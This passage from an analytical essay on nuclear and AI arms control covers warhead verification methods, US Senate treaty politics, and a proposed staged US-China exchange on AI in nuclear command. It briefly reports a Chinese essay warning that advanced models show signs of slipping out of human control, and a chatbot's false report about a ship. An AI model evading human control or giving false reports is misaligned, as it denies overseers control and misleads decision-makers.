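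Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no digital electronics. It has about 500 ordinary components, each around a centimetre across, which inspectors could X-ray or take apart. The device fires a beam of neutrons at an object. Different forms of uranium absorb neutrons of different energies, and lower-energy neutrons travel more slowly, so the arrival times show which energies are missing. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows and displays the count on a row of lights. The raw signal, which could reveal more, passes through only 15 components.

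Even those counts might reveal something, so a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness is placed in the beam to change them. The same foil stays in place for both objects, so the comparison still works. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, which describes an earlier version of the method, calculates that inspectors could still work out an upper limit on the amount of material in the warhead. A filter containing one or two kilograms of plutonium would make that limit too high to be useful.

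In the test, the barrier distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium. This is encouraging, but a warhead is far more complicated than a plate. Kowitt and colleagues also accept that someone could tamper with the components before delivery, and they leave it to later work to decide how two governments would certify the circuit, detector and cables.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that uses no electronics. Neutrons leave bubbles in its detectors, and the method relies on the owner adding some bubbles beforehand.

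Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles in one detector. Before the test, the owner secretly puts 700 bubbles in that detector and fills the others so that each should also end up with about 1,000. If the object is genuine, the inspectors see about 1,000 bubbles in every detector and learn nothing about its shape. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 450 bubbles in the first detector, the total there is about 1,150, well outside the random variation of about 30.

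The owner might try to fill one set of detectors so that a fake warhead passes. The inspectors therefore choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object they are testing. A set filled to suit the fake would give the wrong totals on the reference warhead, so the owner has at best an even chance of escaping detection in each test, and about a 3 percent chance of escaping it five times in a row.

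The method worked on arrangements of metal cubes. Like the information barrier, it can show that a declared warhead is real, but not that a country has declared all its warheads.

### Limited access and delayed data

Inspectors often need an answer to only one question, and managed access means giving them what they need to answer it and little else. The sensor in the INF negotiations did this at a factory gate. Agreements have also limited where inspectors could go or how long inspections would continue. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The INF Treaty ended its inspections after a set period, by which time both countries had destroyed the banned missiles.

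Restrictions on inspection leave gaps in monitoring. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics objected, but Coe and Vaynman reply that easy access to the bases could also have helped the United States choose targets, so Iran might not have signed a deal that required it. Their defence is fair as long as the plants are the hardest part of the programme to hide. The same reasoning would be a poor defence of an AI agreement that opened a company's data centres to inspection but exempted military ones, because a secret project could do all its training in the exempt buildings.

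Governments can also reveal information later, when it is less useful to an attacker. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a way to do this that prevents a government from altering the information in the meantime. The government records each warhead's location and status, adds a long random number, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. It gives its rival only the code, from which the rival cannot work out the record. The government cannot change the record without producing a different code. Months later, the rival can ask to see a few records and check that they match the codes it received.

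Perry and Zhukov's system gives each warhead a "passport", a chain of such codes that covers its whole life. Each update comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys the treaty. The proof can show, for example, that the warhead has not moved to a forbidden site, but it does not reveal where the warhead is. The system combines American and Russian hash functions so that neither country has to trust the other's. The developers showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

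The codes can prove that a government has not altered its records, but not that the records were true when it made them. Perry and Zhukov point out that both militaries already keep careful inventories, and that a government running a false second set might lose track of real weapons. This is a good reason to expect honest records for declared warheads, but a government that hid 100 warheads from the treaty could keep a separate, accurate list of them.

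Delay protects some secrets better than others. A mobile launcher's position is of little use to an attacker a day later, but a silo stays in place for decades. An AI training method probably falls in between, since it loses value as developers find better ones. If a company waited two years to publish its methods, rivals would gain much less from them, but they would also learn of any violations two years late.

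Totals are safer to reveal than details. An attacker can't pick targets from a national total of 1,550 warheads, but inspectors can't check that total at a single base either. Sealed records could help. A government could publish the total, hand over codes for the figures at each base, and reveal a base's figure only when inspectors arrive there.

### Neutral inspectors

A neutral inspector could see everything and tell the other side only whether a country had complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear plants are not supplying weapons programmes, has a similar role. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give it less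 reason to attack.

Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral inspector could in principle remove the conflict between openness and security. But a government may suspect the inspector of keeping quiet about the other side's cheating, or fear that a rival has infiltrated the inspection team, as reportedly happened in Iraq. Neutral inspectors might be especially hard to find for AI, because many people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies they would have to inspect, or might want to later. Washington and Beijing would probably trust a joint team more readily, like the one suggested earlier for company audits, though it would have to see less.

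### The case for secrecy

Perkovich argues that secrecy can make arms control easier. Presidents' memoirs show that secret channels were vital to most major nuclear agreements, including SALT, START, the INF Treaty and the Iran deal. When leaders negotiate in public, opponents at home can attack a concession before anyone knows what the country will get in return.

Perkovich's best example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nikita Khrushchev needed something in return for withdrawing Soviet missiles from Cuba. John F. Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey but, with congressional elections two weeks away, insisted on keeping this secret. Only eight American officials besides Kennedy knew, and the deal stayed secret for years. When it came out, people widely accepted it.

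Perkovich suggests that governments could use the same approach today by privately agreeing on steps that each could see the other take. China could announce that it had stopped producing material for nuclear weapons, and at about the same time the United States could announce that it had no plans to put medium-range missiles on Guam or elsewhere in East Asia. Neither government would have to admit to a deal at first. If the deal later became public, it would be easier to defend because the other side would already have done its part.

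A government can negotiate in secret and still let inspectors check the result. But secret deals create other problems. Turkey was an American ally, and other allies may trust Washington less if they think it might trade away weapons on their territory without telling them. A new president may not know about a private promise or feel bound by it. Secrecy can also mislead the public. For years many Americans believed that Kennedy had won through firmness alone, which may have made later compromises look weaker than they were.

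Secret deals also work only if each side can see what the other does. The Soviet Union could find out whether the missiles had left Turkey. The United States and China could agree privately to stop building very large data centres, because satellites would show whether construction had stopped. But if they agreed privately to stop training more powerful models in the data centres they already had, neither could tell from outside whether the other had stopped.

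## What makes governments willing to open up

Sealed records and neutron filters can make disclosure safer, but a government still has to want an agreement. Analysts can look beforehand for signs that a leader expects to gain from a deal, that people at home will approve it, that officials can negotiate and inspect it, that the military will accept it, and that the rival will probably reciprocate. This is more useful than blaming a lack of "political will" after talks fail, as commentators often do, which explains little if the only evidence for it is the failure itself. The table gives a rough judgement of these conditions in December 2026.

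| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who gains | Yes on warheads, unclear on AI | Yes on AI, little on warheads | Yes, if the limits are cheap |
| Domestic approval | Hard for a treaty, easy for a promise | Easy | Easy |
| Capable officials | Fewer after cuts | Little experience with Washington | Experienced, but experts are isolated |
| Military consent | Strategists divided | Hidden from outsiders | Hidden from outsiders |
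| Rival expected to reciprocate | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

### What the three leaders want

Donald Trump seems to want a nuclear deal. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, he said that the United States, China and Russia should sign a pact capping their warheads, and that Xi Jinping's response had been "very positive", according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). But CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026) says the visit produced few specific public commitments. In April, the American official Christopher Yeaw said that Washington had already given Russia, China and the P5 detailed proposals for more modest first steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

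Trump's position on AI is less clear. On 24 September he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). That week his government agreed to the AI dialogue with China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes officials discussing the guardrails that Trump was rejecting in public. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)), but afterwards he said that guardrails were good.

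Trump may object to rules that would slow American companies but not to talks or to rules for armed forces. If so, a proposal about nuclear command has a better chance with him than a limit on training compute. Perry World House also thinks agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on either AI or nuclear weapons. But even Trump and Xi's understanding on human involvement in military decisions is still only a principle. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

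Xi has more consistently called for AI to stay under human control. In November 2026 an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. It warned that advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that rapidly self-improving AI could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about this danger. The essay is good evidence that the party takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't commit China to disclosing anything. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees "the other as the problem".

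China has less interest in nuclear talks. A study by Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that Beijing seems unconvinced that arms control can make it safer. Chinese officials have also argued that their promise never to use nuclear weapons first is clear enough without further talks. Chatham House thinks they are misjudging their interests, because American strategists are now debating whether to expand the US arsenal in response to China's, and China could not win the arms race that would follow.

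Chatham House thinks Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits mainly to save money for the war in Ukraine. But his government has made talks depend on more than savings. Two days before the treaty expired, Sergei Ryabkov said Russia needed "far-reaching shifts" in the American approach to relations as a whole, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Chatham House argues that peace in Ukraine would lead to arms control only if the Kremlin concluded that it could not solve its security problems by force, and a settlement that gave Russia what it wanted would suggest that it could. Russia has also shown little interest in discussing new technologies with the P5, so it is the least promising of the three countries for an agreement on AI.

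### Sixty-seven senators

An American treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a president needs votes from the other party. Most senators know much less than the president about whether a treaty is safe. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz use a mathematical model to explain why these conditions favour hawks, who give priority to military strength, over doves, who would rather spend less on it.

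Suppose senators think there is a 60 percent chance that a rival would keep its side of a deal, and they believe the president has seen better intelligence than they have. A hawkish president would sign only if the rival could be trusted, so the senators can infer from the signature that the deal is safe. A very dovish president wants to cut weapons whether or not the rival can be trusted and would sign in either case, so the senators would still put the chance at 60 percent.

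The dovish president therefore needs a well-informed hawk in the Senate to vouch for the deal. That senator can demand something in return, usually more military spending in an area the treaty does not cover. Other senators can learn from the endorsement even if they know the president made concessions to get it. For example, if the hawk would want $10 billion to endorse a safe treaty and $50 billion to endorse a dangerous one, an endorsement for $10 billion is good evidence that the treaty is safe.

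Kreps and her colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. Richard Nixon, a Republican hawk, won Senate approval for the SALT I agreements by 88 votes to 2. He promised the military new submarines and bombers, but Henry Kissinger later wrote that these were things the government was "determined to do anyway". Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, had a much harder time with SALT II. Senator Sam Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent in real terms instead of the 3 percent Carter had requested, and Carter eventually offered about 4 percent. Carter withdrew the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

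The second pair shows the same pattern. The Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty, but Barack Obama had to promise $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation to get New START approved, and the vote was 71 to 26. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) adds that he held the vote after the November elections, which gave a few moderate Republicans political cover to support the treaty.

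Four cases are too few to settle the matter. Relations with Moscow were worse when Carter and Obama needed Senate votes, and Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily separate a senator's hawkish views from a wish to deny the other party a success. Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can vary only the leader's reputation. In the survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found that hawks are better placed domestically to start a reconciliation with an enemy.

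Hawks may have more trouble persuading people abroad. In a similar experiment in 2021, researchers told Americans that a future Russian president had closed one of Russia's seven Arctic bases, and asked whether the United States should close any of its nine. About 30 percent said yes if the president had a reputation for favouring military solutions, compared with about 46 percent if he had one for favouring diplomacy. Trump's reputation might therefore help him win support for an agreement at home but make it harder for him to convince China's leaders.

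Hawks may also hold out for too much and reject deals that would benefit both sides. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that this can happen because they can credibly threaten to walk away and renegotiate after an election. Trump's decision to let New START expire and call for an "improved" treaty fits this pattern, though his concern about China could also explain it.

Trump would need Democratic votes for a treaty. In May 2026, ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said that dialogue with China was important but that he had failed to use the Beijing summit to advance American objectives. They would probably accept talks but judge the results harshly.

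Trump might also have to promise more military spending to win Republican votes for a treaty. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama did this to get their treaties approved. But in May 2026 Xi and Putin jointly declared that Trump's planned missile shield threatened global strategic stability, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). More money for the shield could therefore win Senate votes but lead Russia or China to reject the treaty.

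### Avoiding the Senate

A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote with an executive agreement, which binds the country internationally without being a treaty under the US constitution. However, a 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment to limit American weapons in a militarily significant way. Nixon used an act of Congress for SALT I's limits on offensive weapons.

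A president can make a political commitment without a Senate vote, but a successor can drop it, as Trump did in 2018 with Obama's Iran deal. Presidents can also leave treaties without asking the Senate. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences and Trump left the INF Treaty, both of which required only six months' notice. The main advantage of a treaty is that dozens of senators from both parties have publicly supported it, which makes leaving more embarrassing.

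Exchanging information about AI in nuclear command would not limit any weapons, so a president could start the exchange without Congress. To make it last, Congress could write it into the annual defence act, which does not need a two-thirds vote. A later president would then have to either persuade Congress to change the law or openly ignore it.

Xi and Putin face no comparable vote, so they can approve or reverse an agreement quickly. No independent parliament or press will ask whether they are keeping their promises.

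### Negotiators, inspectors and generals

Even a leader determined to reach an agreement needs staff to carry it out. The Federation of American Scientists reports funding cuts at the State Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration's nonproliferation office, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It says the cuts leave the US government less able to carry out a new agreement, even if relations improved. The State Department laid off more than 1,300 people in July 2025, though most did not work on arms control.

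Chatham House is less worried about the immediate loss, because many experts outside government still have the knowledge needed. They can keep unofficial talks going and train younger people, but they cannot inspect missile bases. American inspectors last visited a Russian base in early 2020, so a new inspection team would have few members with recent experience. A team for nuclear AI would also need people who understand both warning systems and AI models, and technology companies can pay such people far more than the government does. Hiring them would be better evidence that Washington is serious than another summit declaration.

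Russia has an experienced negotiator in Ryabkov, but Chatham House notes that visa restrictions and Russian sanctions on foreign think tanks have made it harder for Russian experts to meet their foreign counterparts. Chinese and American officials have no history of working closely together on arms control.

Kreps and colleagues consider the support of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, necessary but not always sufficient for a treaty. Chatham House doubts that the United States can negotiate cuts until its strategists settle whether the present arsenal is large enough to deter both Russia and China. An exchange about AI could begin before they settle that question.

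Outsiders can see little of the equivalent debates in China and Russia. Xi has removed many senior officers since 2023, including commanders of the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. This suggests the military could not openly block an agreement he wanted. But officers who fear for their careers may be reluctant to tell foreigners anything their superiors have not approved word for word.

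### Does it take a crisis?

The experts consulted by Chatham House thought that arms control between the United States and Russia was most likely to emerge from a crisis. Both governments seem to believe that stronger forces will keep them safe, and most of the experts thought that only a serious scare would change that belief. Their example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was followed within a year by a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

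But American, British and Soviet negotiators had already been working on a test ban since 1958 and had got stuck on how to inspect underground tests. The crisis gave their leaders a reason to set that problem aside and agree on the rest, though other crises had very different results.

| Crisis | What was already under way | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Four years of talks on a test ban | Hotline and partial test ban in 1963 |
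| Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Plans to announce talks on long-range weapons | Talks began more than a year late |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | SALT II, signed and before the Senate | Carter withdrew the treaty |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | The Strategic Stability Dialogue | Washington suspended the dialogue |

Governments have also reached agreements without a crisis. The SALT I talks began in 1969, while relations were improving. Negotiators finished New START in about a year, less than two years after Russia's war with Georgia damaged relations.

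The Cuban crisis was unusual because both leaders nearly lost control of events and then backed down. In 1979 and 2022, American leaders blamed the other side's aggression rather than a shared danger. Such a crisis can increase the need for an agreement while making it politically impossible. It is also easy to overrate how much governments learn from crises, because historians can study only the nuclear crises that did not end in nuclear war.

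Political will can therefore arise without a crisis, though a crisis can help leaders finish work that others have prepared. Officials could draft texts on AI in nuclear command now, so that leaders have something to sign if a scare makes them willing. The chatbot's false report about a Chinese cargo ship may have had a small effect of this kind in September 2026.

### What makes an offer believable

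As in the earlier example of an audit, a rival learns most from an offer that an insincere government would be reluctant to copy. Such an offer requires a government to give something up, is hard to reverse, can be checked by others, and stays in force after a change of leader.

John F. Kennedy's offer in June 1963 met some of these conditions at once and the rest later. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. This was a sacrifice, because American weapons designers wanted more tests, and the Soviet Union could check it by looking for fallout. Kennedy could have reversed the decision the next day, but the treaty signed that August made a reversal harder. Lyndon Johnson kept to the treaty after Kennedy's death in November.

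Putin's 2025 offer to keep New START's limits was much weaker by these standards. Russia would have given up little, accepted no inspections and been free to stop at any time, so the offer was poor evidence of its intentions.

A country that is weaker than its rival may need to see a larger first step before it reciprocates. In a second version of the 2021 experiment, Russia began with nine Arctic bases and the United States with seven. Only 18 percent of Americans wanted to close any bases in return when Russia closed one, but 44 percent did when it closed seven. In the version where the United States began with more bases, a larger Russian step raised support only from 37 to 45 percent. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so a token American gesture might not persuade Chinese officials to reciprocate, though they may not think like Americans answering a survey.

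One advantage of information as a signal is that nobody can take it back once it is shared. For the same reason, a government would be unwise to reveal everything at once.

### A staged offer on nuclear AI

Suppose the United States and China could each gain 5 from a full exchange about AI in their nuclear systems, but a country that revealed everything and got nothing back would lose 8. Washington should reveal everything first only if it thought Beijing was more than 62 percent likely (8/13) to reciprocate. If it instead divided the exchange into four equal stages and stopped as soon as Beijing failed to respond, it would risk only 2 at the start, and a 29 percent chance (2/7) would be enough.

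Beijing could also reciprocate for three stages and then stop. Washington's loss would still be limited to one unanswered stage, provided that the pieces of information were not much more revealing together than separately. The table shows what the stages might contain.

| Stage | What each side shows | How the other side checks | When a side may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its written rule on who must authorise a launch and what evidence that person must see | Compares the rule with published law and doctrine | The other publishes nothing within six months |
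| 2 | A confidential list of what AI does in warning and planning | Asks questions and compares the list with its own intelligence | The other omits a known use and will not explain why |
| 3 | An exercise with false alarms in a mock command post | Watches how officers respond | The other refuses a return visit within a year |
| 4 | A yearly exercise, and notice before AI takes on a new function | Compares each notice with earlier lists | After giving 12 months' notice |

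Washington should go first in stage 1, because it has already made a broader public promise than China and would reveal little by spelling out the details. In stage 2 the two sides should exchange their lists simultaneously, so that neither can trim its own after reading the other's.

The mock command post in stage 3 would protect the real screens and communications, but each side could rehearse, so a good performance would not prove that officers would question a real alarm. The visitors would still learn what the host's procedures are supposed to be, and the officers would meet people they might need to contact in a crisis. By stage 4, Washington should have put its obligations into law, and Beijing could put its own in published military regulations.

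The plan also has to allow for disputes over other issues. China broke off nuclear talks because of a dispute over Taiwan, and it insists that Washington must respect its "core interests" before the talks can resume. The two governments could agree that such a dispute may delay the next stage but does not cancel the earlier ones. Beijing might ignore that agreement, but the rules published in stage 1 would still be public.

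### The case against openness

Sceptics think rivals will exploit any openness. In 2023, members of the House Armed Services Committee called the extension of New START "naive" and said that Russia "cannot be trusted". They argued that unenforceable agreements do nothing for American security. The Soviet Union gave some grounds for this distrust when it joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

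That treaty had no inspections, so it is a better argument for checking promises than for refusing them. A staged exchange would also leave the United States with every weapon and AI system it had before. If China lied in its list, the United States would have given away a general description of its own software and learned what China was prepared to claim. It would lose something, but much less than if it gave up a weapon while a rival secretly kept its own.

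Another objection is that the United States and China would not be equally honest. Congress, journalists and whistleblowers make it hard for an American government to hide a violation, while China's government faces far less scrutiny. But because of that same openness, China already knows a great deal about American nuclear forces from budgets and congressional hearings. Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from an equal exchange, which may be one reason Beijing is reluctant.

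Sceptics also argue that a country that leads in AI should not slow down. This argument has little bearing on nuclear command, because telling a rival that a person must confirm each warning does not delay any American laboratory. It is much stronger against limits on frontier AI, where a pause could give away a real advantage.

One reply is that a leading country can get the most in return for restraint while it still has a lead to give up. But the United States cannot know whether China will catch up, and a country that thinks it is ahead is clearly tempted to assume it will stay ahead.
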